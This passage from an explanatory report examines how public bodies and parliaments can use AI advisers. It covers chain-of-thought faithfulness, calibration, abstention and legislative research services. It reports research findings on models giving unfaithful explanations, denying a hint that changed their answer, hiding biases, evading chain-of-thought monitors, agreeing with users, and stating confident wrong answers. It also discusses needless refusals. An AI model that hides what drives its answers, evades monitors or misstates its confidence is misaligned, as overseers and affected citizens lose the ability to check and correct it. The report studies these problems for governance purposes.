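In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, using multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation can still leave out what influenced the answer. When further training taught a model to exploit hints more often, it still mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *Can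 We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models denied seeing a hint that had changed their answer.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, models disclosed it 53.9% of the time on average. A clerk gives this kind of hint when asking for support for a conclusion the minister already favours. A keyword search found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an official who reads only the answer would miss most of the disclosures. The exact rates depend on the scoring method, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

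*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on decisions about job applications, loans and university admissions, which are closer to official work than multiple-choice questions with planted hints. A language model read a few files and proposed factors that might matter, and software then created paired versions of up to 2,500 files for each factor. The researchers reported a factor if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the models cited it in their reasoning in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. The ministry's example would just meet that criterion.

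They found such factors in all three tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as decisive in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in better English or a more formal tone by 3.3 to 4.8 points.

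The models in this study date from 2025, and the paired versions may have differed in more than the intended factor. The method also can't find a factor that nobody proposes, but it is reasonably good at finding the ones it tests. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide the reason, the method detected 85% of the planted biases.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) raises a further doubt about citations. Seven open models had to name the legal authority for their verdicts, and they named the correct one in 67% to 100% of answers. The researchers then swapped the authority in the question and kept the facts. For example, they might first ask whether prison staff violated the right to private life by reading a detainee's medical letters, then ask whether the same act violated the ban on torture. On cases from the European Court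 of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, the verdict changed in 30% to 77% of these pairs of questions.

An unchanged verdict doesn't always indicate a fault, because two authorities can lead to the same result. Each comparison also covered only about 30 cases. In one set of human rights cases, rewording the question was enough to change 14% to 23% of the verdicts, compared with 31% to 59% when the authority changed. Even so, the study suggests that a correct citation is weak evidence that the verdict depended on the cited law.

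Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the standard test is too harsh, because an explanation can omit a hint by being incomplete, as any short account of a complex computation must be. The small models they tested failed the standard test in at least 80% of cases. When the researchers replaced each failed chain of thought with three dots, the answer often changed, which means that the text had helped to produce the answer even though it omitted the hint. When one model wrote 16 explanations of an answer influenced by a professor's supposed opinion, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was almost 90%. Extra attempts barely helped when the hint was hidden in the formatting.

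Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of a chain of thought useless. But for a public body, an incomplete explanation may be as harmful as an unfaithful one. If a claimant is refused partly because of her broken English and the explanation doesn't mention it, she has the same grievance whether the model left it out for lack of space or for some other reason.

It is unclear whether newer models will be easier to check. Developers now report on monitorability, or how well an observer can tell from a model's chain of thought what drives its behaviour. In one test, described in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), researchers change an input, see whether the model's behaviour changes, and check whether a monitor can infer the reason from the text. The model card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability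 compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI adds in its safety overview that Astra could evade chain-of-thought monitors, though mainly in tests that instructed it to. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning concealed within ordinary text.

Anthropic, by contrast, reports that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning is a good reflection of what the model then does. Both companies were assessing their own products, mostly for dangerous behaviour, so neither report gives a disclosure rate for legal or administrative advice. Future systems may also write out less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can do more of its computation without writing it out. Safety experts feared that other companies would follow and take the design further, until people could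 no longer read the models' reasoning. A public body that relies on a readable chain of thought could therefore lose that safeguard when it upgrades its system.

### Whether stated reasons are enough

There is a serious argument that public bodies don't need faithful explanations from an AI adviser, because the law rarely demands them from people. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a lower court had let livestock market agencies question the Secretary of Agriculture about how he reached an order limiting what they could charge. The US Supreme Court ruled that he should never have been questioned this way, and compared his position to a judge's. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) quotes a related American rule, that courts judge an order on the grounds the record shows it was based on. An agency therefore can't defend its order in court with new reasons, but the court will not usually investigate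 whether the official had hidden ones.

This restraint is partly practical, since human minds are hard to inspect. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, cites psychological research showing that people often can't report what influenced their judgments. An examiner who refuses a disability claim, for example, may not know her real reasons. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. A sympathetic portrayal of the defendant swayed the judges, while precedent swayed GPT-4o. If courts accept the written reasons of judges whom sympathy can influence, it seems inconsistent to demand that software give a full account of what caused its advice.

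On this view, where an argument comes from doesn't affect whether it is sound. A caseworker can check the payslips, read both regulations and work out the average himself. If the argument is sound, he can adopt it as his own reason, just as a judge can adopt a good argument from a lawyer whose only motive is to win.

An argument can be sound and still hide a bias. The two care workers in the example received opposite answers with equally plausible reasons, and so did the loan applicants in Arcuschin and colleagues' test. A reviewer who sees one file at a time has no grounds for objecting to either answer. The problem appears only when someone compares the files. If a single system handles 50,000 claims and an irrelevant factor shifts its approval rate by four percentage points, the number of approvals changes by 2,000. A prejudiced caseworker, by contrast, affects only his own files, and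 his colleagues may have different prejudices.

American courts can look beyond an official's stated reasons and examine their thinking after a strong showing of bad faith. According to *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), in areas such as employment and housing, statistical evidence that a process disproportionately excludes a race or gender can be enough to make the decision-maker explain it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) notes that administrative law contains no general duty to give reasons but does require officials to ignore irrelevant information. Even a well-argued rationale can't show whether irrelevant information, such as a claimant's grammar, influenced the advice.

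*Morgan* is also a weaker precedent for software than it first appears. Questioning a cabinet member about his thoughts is intrusive and unreliable, and nobody can make him decide the same case again with one fact changed. A ministry can rerun a case this way with an AI adviser hundreds of times at little cost. Caputo adds that a correction to one system applies to every case it handles, whereas overturning one examiner's decision may not change how she decides the next. He opposes making agencies translate AI outputs into conventional reasons for the courts, because this would test only whether they can give a convincing account. He wants courts to ask instead whether the agency properly audited its system.

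The argument from *Morgan* is strongest where the facts and the rules determine a single answer. Once the caseworker knows which regulation applies, only one average is correct, and how the system reached it hardly matters. The argument is weakest where the rules permit several answers, because good reasons can be given for each. Unless a statute grants a right to an explanation, a public body needs evidence about what drives the advice mainly for these discretionary questions.

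### What each view implies for design

If stated reasons are enough, the system should give officials arguments they can check independently. It should set out the rule, the facts and the inference as separate steps, and include the best argument for the opposite answer. The screen should present the rationale as an argument for the official to assess. It should not use a label such as "how the system decided", which would encourage her to treat the rationale as a record of what produced the advice. Caputo also suggests checking an explanation's citations against the record, and testing its claims about the decisive factors against the system's behaviour in similar cases.

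If hidden influences matter, the ministry has to run counterfactual tests before deployment and after every change of model. It should vary factors that shouldn't affect the result, such as names, grammar and the answer the caseworker seems to want, as well as facts that should change it. Experienced staff and claimants' organisations can suggest factors that an automated search would miss. The ministry should make the changes itself and compare the results, because Arcuschin and colleagues note that earlier research found language models can't reliably write the smallest change to a case that would alter their own decision.

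These tests need many pairs. In a test of 200 pairs, a four-point shift might come from 40 flips that split 24 to 16, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. With 2,500 pairs and the same rates, 500 flips would split 300 to 200, which chance would almost never produce. A small pilot that finds no bias is therefore little reassurance. A significant result also needs interpretation, because the factor may be a legitimate one that the explanation failed to mention.

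Some researchers hope to inspect a model's internal computation directly, which could reveal a hidden influence without thousands of paired files. Caputo thinks this could eventually give courts a better view of an AI system's reasoning than they have of an official's, but he acknowledges current techniques show only a limited amount about how large models work.

Both sides can agree on using a simpler model where one is enough. A short program can average the payslips, compare the result with the limit and print each step, and that printout is a faithful explanation. Arunkumar V likewise recommends building explanations of eligibility decisions from the rules used to make those decisions. Young describes a method that combines the two approaches by having a language model translate a question into program code, which ordinary software then runs to compute the answer. The computation can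 be inspected, but the language model can still mistranslate the question, and the method doesn't extend to open-ended questions.

Whether hours are "exceptional" is such a question. The ministry could replace "exceptional" with a fixed number, such as 48 hours a week, and have the program apply it. Every refusal would then have a faithful explanation, but a claimant who worked 47 hours would lose the chance to argue that her case was exceptional. The people who write the rules, not the system's builder, should decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile, because it is a question of policy.

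## How should the system state what it does not know?

When a caseworker asks whether the care worker's hours were "exceptional", the system may give no clear answer because it missed the relevant ruling, or because no such ruling exists. In the first case the caseworker should search further, and in the second he has to make the judgment himself. The system should therefore describe the gap precisely enough for the official to know what to do next.

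### Four kinds of limitation

An AI adviser can run into four different limits, and each needs its own kind of statement.

| Limit | Poor statement | Useful statement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or outdated sources | "This answer may not reflect recent developments." | "The collection holds tribunal rulings up to 31 March. Search the tribunal's register for later rulings on regulation 9." |
| Uncertain facts or forecasts | "The number of households affected is hard to predict." | "Between 30,000 and 45,000 households would lose the benefit (80% probability). The range is wide mainly because the latest income survey is two years old." |
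| Unsettled law | "She worked exceptional hours (70% confidence)." | "Regulation 9 does not define 'exceptional hours'. Of three tribunal rulings found, two counted a seasonal peak as exceptional and one did not. None is binding." |
| Questions of value | "The evidence supports a limit of 2,000." | "A limit of 2,200 would cover about 12,000 more households and cost 25 million more a year. Whether that is worth the money is for parliament to decide." |

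Software can detect some missing sources. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a system for questions about tax documents that declines to answer when no passage it retrieves is similar enough to the question. This works when the question lies outside the collection's subject. It would not have helped the care worker, because regulation 8 closely matches a question about average earnings, and the system would have answered without regulation 9. A system should therefore state what its collection covers, and up to what date, even when the search seems to have succeeded.

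A system does not always need to refuse to answer when its sources leave a gap. In an example from *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), the question is whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused, and the retrieved passage states only that the court may excuse someone who cannot be impartial. The researchers rank the answer "No", with an explanation of what the passage does and doesn't state, above a reply that the passage is insufficient. When the relevant passages are no longer in the collection, they prefer a refusal to even a fluent answer.

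Permitting a model to admit ignorance can make its answers harder to check. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) tested four models on Taiwanese law. When the prompt allowed them to leave out citations, three of them named an exact article in only about 5% of answers, but 85.7% of these three models' answers still invoked the law in phrases such as "under the Civil Code". A support check should treat such a phrase as a claim without a source.

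The system may also lack facts about the case. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports a finding by Yang and co-authors that models given incomplete prompts silently assumed the missing details 41.1% of the time. If the system answers without being given the care worker's usual hours, it should state the figure it assumed. For forecasts, a good example to follow is *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for intelligence analysts. Analysts must name the causes of their uncertainty, such as old or scarce information, and, where appropriate, the developments that would change their judgment.

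AI systems can easily misreport unsettled law as settled. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested three consumer AI systems on 60 Indian contract-law cases. One case turned on whether a 2018 amendment applied to older contracts. India's Supreme Court had ruled in 2022 that it did not, but recalled that ruling in 2024. Meta AI treated the question as settled and rated its confidence at 10 out of 10.

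When the law is unsettled, adding a percentage to an answer doesn't adequately explain what is uncertain. "70% confidence" might mean a 70% chance that a tribunal would side with the care worker. That forecast could help the caseworker, but it is no use to the tribunal, which has to decide what the regulation means.

The adviser can estimate what each income limit would cost and whom it would exclude, but how to weigh the two is a question of value that data cannot settle. ODNI's rules forbid analysts to let a preference for a policy shape their judgments. An AI adviser needs the same rule. The adviser should also list the effects that matter to each side of the debate, because leaving one out would also favour a policy.

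### Standing disclaimers

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) quotes the notice that ChatGPT's users see: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." This notice may alert a first-time user to possible errors, but it can't help anyone decide which answer to check.

A warning is informative only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with correct ones. Suppose the ministry's adviser answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. If the same warning appears under all 100 answers, a caseworker who reads it still faces a 10% chance of error. If it instead appears under eight of the 10 wrong answers and nine of the 90 correct ones, an answer with the warning is wrong 47% of the time (8 / 17), and an answer without it 2% of the time (2 / 83). The written cautions that a court required for COMPAS scores in *State v. Loomis* have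 a weakness similar to that of the uniform warning, since they don't vary with the reliability of the individual score.

### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the statements it makes with 80% confidence are correct. If the ministry collects 100 statements to which its adviser assigned 90% confidence, and experienced staff find that 78 are correct, the adviser was overconfident on those statements.

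- Overconfidence = 90% − 78% = 12 percentage points

If such statements were really right 90% of the time, chance would produce a result this bad less than once in 1,000 tests.

An average over all confidence levels can hide overconfidence and underconfidence. Suppose staff check 100 statements made with 90% confidence and find 78 correct, then check 100 made with 60% confidence and find 72 correct. Across all 200 statements, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, although the system is 12 points overconfident in the first group and 12 points underconfident in the second. Researchers therefore often group statements by confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the sizes of the gaps. This average is called the expected calibration error, and here it is 12 points.

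A system can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell a strong claim from a weak one. This happens if 60% of claims succeed and the system gives every claim a 60% chance. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to separate strong claims from weak ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct statement and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. The 100 statements above score 0.186 ((78 × 0.1² + 22 × 0.9²) / 100). If the system had stated 78% instead of 90%, they would have scored 0.172.

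### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from mid-2025 or earlier on questions that ranged from science trivia to logic problems from the US law school admission test. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy depended on difficulty. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, their stated confidence was 34.2% and the real chance was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92%. Overconfidence on harder questions is a problem for a public body, whose staff are most likely to want advice on those questions.

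Some newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some nearly impossible to answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, where lower is better, at 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, at 0.105. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of the newest Google models in the test.

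Forecasts seem to be harder. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Even the best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an expected calibration error of 12 points. It was also the only model to do better than giving every event a 40% chance, the share of events that occurred. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning was the worst calibrated, with an error of 39.5 points. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, by contrast, GPT-5 was better calibrated at its standard and high reasoning settings than at its low one. Extra reasoning may help more with calculations than with forecasts.

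The most direct legal evidence is John and colleagues' test from early 2026. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, got seven of the 60 cases wrong and rated its confidence at 9 or more out of 10 on four of those. Perplexity got 14 wrong, nine of them with confidence that high, and Meta AI got 19 wrong, all with confidence that high. All three systems did worst on the ten cases about the amended law, getting between five and seven right, which suggests that confident mistakes are likely where rules have recently changed. The test was small, and its prompt told the systems to act as a senior jurist and give a definitive verdict, which may have raised their stated confidence. All of these tests also predate the current flagship models, so a public body's own tests should cover calibration too.

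*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal numbers contain a well-calibrated estimate of how likely their answers are to be correct, but that their stated confidence hardly reflects it. The researchers reduced the error in stated confidence by reading this estimate and steering the stated confidence to match. This method requires access to the model's internals.

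A public body without such access can at least avoid asking a model to rate its own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the confidence models assigned to the same answer when it was presented as their own and as the user's. For some wrong answers, the models correctly assigned almost no confidence to the user's version but up to 60% to their own.

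### When the system should decline to answer

Abstention means declining to answer and saying why. Whether the system should abstain depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, L the harm from a wrong answer and a the harm from declining, and assume that a right answer does no harm.

- Expected cost of answering = (1 − p) × L
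- Expected cost of declining = a

Let p be the probability that the answer is correct, L the loss from a wrong answer, and a the loss from declining to answer. The system should answer only if the expected loss from answering, (1 − p) × L, is less than a, so p must exceed 1 − a/L. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as declining (L = 20, a = 1), the threshold is 95%. At 90% confidence, the expected loss from answering is 2, so it is better to decline. At 97%, the expected loss is 0.6, so it is better to answer.

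Kalai and colleagues propose a change to test scoring that follows the same rule. The instructions would state a threshold t. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn none, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 95%, a wrong answer loses 19 points. Compared with a right answer, a wrong answer then scores 20 points less and declining scores one point less, as in the example.

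L is small for a background briefing. A parliamentary clerk who gets a wrong figure for housing costs in another country can check it before anyone votes, and colleagues may notice the mistake. With L = 3, the threshold is 67%. L is much larger for a ruling on someone's liberty, because nobody can give back months wrongly spent in custody. With L = 200, the threshold is 99.5%. Showing that a system meets this threshold would take about 600 test answers without an error, since a system that was wrong 0.5% of the time would still pass such a test in about one attempt in 20. Until a system has passed that test on comparable cases, it should not recommend an outcome, though it can still fetch documents.

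L can also differ between two answers to the same question. The care worker could lose her home over a wrong refusal, whereas the ministry can often recover a wrong payment. The ministry might set L at 20 for advice to refuse and at 5 for advice to pay, which gives thresholds of 95% and 80%. These numbers are value judgments, and the office that saves time through quick answers often doesn't suffer from the mistakes. The public body should therefore set them openly rather than leave them to the vendor.

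The rule also depends on calibration. If a system states 96% confidence but is right only 84% of the time, it clears the 95% threshold, and each answer has an expected loss of 3.2, compared with 1 for declining. Before applying the rule, the ministry should replace the stated confidence with the accuracy it has measured at that confidence level.

Ordinary software should then apply the threshold, because a model may follow it only partly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Gemma 27B, a fairly small model, responded to the thresholds in its instructions but weighted its own confidence only about two-thirds as heavily as the threshold.

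A system can also be too cautious. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. In Demir's test with missing court holdings, Jev, a model that returns only probabilities, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the items that had no correct one, less often than any text-generating model. But it also declined to pick one in 26% of the items that did have a correct holding, compared with less than 8% for each text-generating model. Compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious text-generating model, Jev made about 130 fewer wrong citations on the items without a correct holding, but over 660 more needless refusals on the others. On those figures alone, Jev's extra caution is worthwhile only if a wrong citation does at least five times as much harm as a needless refusal. Demir knows of no study that has estimated this ratio for legal research.

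### How readers respond to stated uncertainty

A statement of limits helps only if it makes readers doubt the wrong answers more than the right ones. General hedging doesn't seem to do this. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that hedged wording made people less confident in AI answers and less likely to accept them, without making them more accurate. In an experiment by Zhang and co-authors, people shown numerical scores did follow high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A low score should therefore come with something that helps the caseworker resolve the doubt, such as a link to regulation 9.

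Confident wording can mislead users. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier research finding that models writing in English were less accurate when they expressed certainty. Users still preferred answers that sounded more certain, and training on their preferences reinforces the habit. Citations can also increase trust even when they give weak support, according to research cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), so links could undo the effect of a carefully worded warning.

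Experience may influence people more than wording does. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of AI advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the stated confidence. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students and asked them to rate how often they checked AI output. Those who had repeatedly come across invented citations averaged 4.2 out of 5, and those who never had averaged 2.8. The students were not a random sample, and those who check more would also find more invented citations. Still, a ministry could try showing caseworkers real mistakes from its own system, along with the system's past error rate on similar questions.

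### Fixed probability vocabularies

Human advisers have long had to express uncertainty to people who don't share their expertise, and some organisations have defined the words their advisers use to do so. The IPCC, the UN panel that assesses climate science, calls this "calibrated language" in its guidance for authors (IPCC, 2010). The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) prescribes its own set of terms for intelligence analysts.

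| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | Above 99% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 80–95% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | Below 1% | 1–5% |

The word "likely" covers a 60% chance in a US intelligence report but not in an IPCC report, where the term would be "about as likely as not". A public body should therefore choose one scale and print the numbers next to the words, as in "likely (55–80%)". In experiments with both vocabularies, readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers were in the sentence than when they had to look them up in a table.

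Both organisations also separate the likelihood of an event from confidence in the evidence behind the estimate. ODNI forbids analysts to put the two in one sentence because readers could confuse them. An AI adviser might write: "The reform will likely (55–80%) reduce spending in its first year. Confidence in this estimate is low because it relies on a single survey." Confidence levels need definitions too. The National Intelligence University found that an earlier version of ODNI's rules required confidence levels without defining them, so analysts and agencies used them inconsistently.

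A fixed vocabulary makes the wording consistent but doesn't make the underlying probabilities accurate. If a language model chooses the official term, the term will reflect the model's overconfidence. The software should instead choose the term based on the model's accuracy in earlier tests. In the ministry's sample, statements with 90% confidence were right 78% of the time, so on the US scale the caseworker should see "likely" instead of the "very likely" that the model's own figure would have produced.

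## What does a legislature need from an AI adviser?

Members of a legislature disagree about what the law should achieve, so an AI adviser has to be useful to people with opposing aims, including those who want to defeat the bill it has just summarised. Human research staff have long worked under this constraint, and their rules are a good starting point.

### The example of human research services

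The US Congress has two well-known advisory bodies. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, answers questions from members and committees and writes background reports on policy. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills would cost. Congress created the CBO in 1974, during a struggle with President Nixon over spending, so that lawmakers would not have to rely on the president's figures.

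Both bodies serve the majority and the minority. This protects the bodies as well as the minority, because today's opposition may control their budgets after the next election. But CBO puts committee work first, so an individual member's request may have to wait.

Neither body recommends a policy. On the housing-benefit bill, such a service would describe the effects of an income limit of 2,000 and of 2,200, and leave the choice to the members. CBO also explains the basis of its cost estimates, so critics can dispute particular assumptions.

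Finally, the services keep members' requests confidential. A question can reveal an amendment a member is planning, or her doubts about her own party's bill, and she may not ask it if her opponents could find out.

Confidentiality can conflict with publishing assumptions. CBO publishes its estimates for bills that committees have approved but keeps early work on unannounced proposals private. CRS has published its general reports since 2018, but its memos to individual members remain confidential. A parliament could do the same with an AI adviser by publishing the material everyone uses and keeping each member's questions confidential.

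### How far an AI adviser can meet these duties

In one respect, an AI adviser can serve members more equally than human staff can. Answering another question costs little, so a party with three seats could get as much help as the government, but only if parliament supplies the system. According to *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments, some members use their parliamentary allowances to buy AI tools that no parliamentary contract covers. Those members may get better or worse advice than their colleagues, and parliament has no control over how the vendor handles their data.

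Members who use the same system may still get different facts, because language models tend to agree with the person asking. A parliament can reduce this problem by having staff check one factual briefing on each bill and give it to every member. The adviser would then take its facts from that briefing when answering members' questions.

Instructing an AI adviser not to recommend an option is easier than ensuring that it lists the options fairly. If it offers three possible limits, 1,800, 2,000 and 2,200, the middle one looks moderate, and a member who wants no limit won't find her position on the list. The list should include the current law and every alternative that a party has formally proposed, with the same kinds of information about each. A member may also want the best arguments for her side. The adviser can write them and remain neutral, provided it labels them as one-sided and would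 do equally good work for her opponents.

A language model can't meet the duty to publish assumptions just by explaining its estimate, because the explanation may not describe how it arrived at the number. Ordinary software should calculate the estimate from published inputs. Suppose 50,000 households qualify for the housing benefit under the old law but have incomes above the new limit, 75% of them claim it, and each claimant receives 2,000 a year. The software would multiply these figures to estimate a saving of 75 million a year.

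- Households losing the benefit = 50,000 × 75% = 37,500
- Yearly saving = 37,500 × 2,000 = 75 million

An opposition member who believes that only 60% of these households claim the benefit can change that figure and get a saving of 60 million, while a minister who believes 90% do gets 90 million. Both can then look for better evidence on the claim rate. Publishing the calculation also shows what it leaves out, such as people who would work fewer hours to stay below the limit. The language model can still help by finding data and explaining the result.

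Confidentiality is probably the hardest duty to meet. A log of the whole advisory process makes errors traceable, but it also contains the questions members want to keep secret. A parliament could restrict access to each member's log to that member's own office, publish only totals, and forbid the vendor to keep the questions or train models on them. These protections would be much weaker if members used a system run by the ministries they scrutinise.

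An AI adviser can also reveal confidential documents. The IPU warns that a tool with access to unpublished committee papers could include them in its output and so break parliamentary rules. Participants at the Rome meeting proposed labelling sensitive documents so that AI tools ignore them, which works only if staff apply the labels consistently. It would be safer for the search software to check which documents a member may read before it retrieves any, so that the language model never receives restricted documents and can't quote them.

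Like a human research service, an AI adviser has to be available whenever parliament is sitting. Two weeks before the Rome meeting, a provider switched off the model that one parliament was using, and the parliament had to find, test and validate a replacement at short notice. A parliament that keeps its own set of test questions and has already tried a second model would lose less time if this happened during the final debate on a bill.

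### What parliaments have built

Several parliaments use AI to sort documents, which leaves most of the judgment to people. The Italian Senate can receive thousands of amendments to a single bill, and its staff need to find similar ones so that senators can vote on them together. *Clustering Similar Amendments at the Italian Senate* (Agnoloni, Marchetti and co-authors, 2022) describes software that groups amendments with similar wording. The paper reports that standard methods of comparing text failed in many difficult cases, and that the software did much better once it accounted for the particular features of amendments.

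Comparing text is not enough to group amendments correctly, as the housing-benefit bill shows. Amendments replacing "2,000" with "2,200" and with "1,800" are almost identical as text, but the first makes the benefit more generous and the second makes it less generous. Conversely, "delete section 4" has the same effect as a page of text that repeals section 4 line by line. If the software groups amendments wrongly and nobody notices, members may lose the chance to vote on a distinct proposal. Staff should confirm each group, and the member who proposed an amendment should be able to have it removed from its group.

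Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses a family of tools called Ulysses to classify bills, find related ones and group citizens' comments on them. The main risk in finding related bills is missing one. Grouping comments involves more judgment. If the software puts "the limit is too low" and "there should be no limit" into one group called "criticism of the limit", deputies can no longer see that the critics want different things.

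Other projects give the system a larger role. Italy's Chamber of Deputies has developed GENAI4LEX-B, which uses generative AI for tasks such as summarising amendments and checking bills against drafting standards. Officials in New Zealand tried using AI to write first drafts of explanatory notes, which accompany a bill and explain its purpose to members. Estonia has used AI to check bills for errors. When AI checks for errors, the drafter can review each flagged passage and accept or reject the correction. Using AI to draft an explanatory note is riskier, because many members will read the note instead of the bill. If the note states that the ministry "will average earnings" when the bill only allows the ministry to do so, a member may vote for the bill believing that it guarantees this safeguard.

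Qazinform's *Kazakhstan's Qurultay and IPU discuss digital transformation and parliamentary cooperation* reports that Dinara Zakiyeva, Deputy Speaker of Kazakhstan's parliament, presented a draft law on children's digital security that she had developed with the AI-Quryltai platform. The article gives no measure of the draft's quality. A parliament could obtain one by giving the same instructions to experienced drafters and having others compare the drafts without knowing who or what wrote them.

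In the European Parliament, the problem seems to be both the amount of text and its quality. Update EU's *AI píše pozměňovací návrhy i otázky pro Evropskou komisi* ("AI writes amendments and questions for the European Commission") cites unnamed parliamentary sources who told another outlet that amendments written with chatbots could refer to laws that don't exist. Others claimed that members were using AI to inflate their apparent activity with amendments and written questions, and that the Commission was using AI to answer the questions. These claims are hard to verify. But AI does make amendments easier to write, while members still need time to consider each one, so a parliament that gives its members a drafting tool may soon also need a tool to sort the amendments.

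### How widely legislators use AI

The most cited figure on AI use, that 88% of parliaments report using it, comes from preliminary data for the IPU's World e-Parliament Report 2026. The final report, published in November 2026, draws on a survey of 118 chambers in 89 countries, according to Rey (2026), in *Governance, Data, Technology*.

The 88% figure counts institutions, not individual legislators. A parliament that only transcribes its debates with AI may count the same as one where members draft bills with it. The IPU's *World e-Parliament Survey* (2025) may also miss some AI use, because a parliament's IT department often leads the work of answering the 77 questions. That department knows which systems it has installed, but not necessarily which chatbots members and their staff use on their own phones. The IPU describes much AI use in parliaments as informal and undeclared.

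Surveying users can reveal some of this hidden use. One French survey covered 518 parliamentary assistants, who do much of the research and drafting for members. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points. That doesn't account for other problems, such as assistants hiding their use or the survey mainly attracting people interested in AI.

Analyses of Canadian and Dutch parliamentary speeches in 2026 instead used a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. This avoids self-reporting, but the results depend on the detector's error rates. Let f be the share of speeches the detector flags, s the share of AI-written speeches it catches, and q the share of human-written speeches it flags by mistake.

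- Share of speeches written with AI = (f − q) / (s − q)

Suppose a detector flags 12% of speeches and catches 80% of those written with AI. If it wrongly flags 5% of human speeches, the true share written with AI is about 9%, or (12 − 5) / (80 − 5). If it wrongly flags 10%, the true share is only about 3%, or (12 − 10) / (80 − 10). Parliamentary speeches are full of set phrases, which could make false alarms more common than in other writing. Researchers can check this by running the detector on speeches from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

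Even an accurate detector of AI-written text can identify only whether a person or an AI produced the wording. It would flag a speech in which AI polished a member's own argument, but could miss one in which AI supplied the argument and a human assistant rewrote it, even though AI influenced the second speech more.

Members have always read out speeches that their staff wrote, so it isn't obvious that they should have to disclose help from AI. Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) reports on a study of politicians' use of AI and presents the lack of disclosure as a problem. The case for disclosure is stronger for laws than for speeches, because a law binds people who never chose the member. Before voting on a draft law, other members also need to know whether someone has checked its references and definitions.

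### What the IPU guidelines ask for

In 2024, the IPU published guidelines for parliaments, written with parliamentary staff from several countries. *About the Guidelines* says that parliaments should begin with small pilot projects with clear benefits and manageable risks. They should also ensure human oversight, prioritize transparency and accountability, and teach their staff about data and AI. The guidelines state that AI should support human deliberation and decisions without replacing them.

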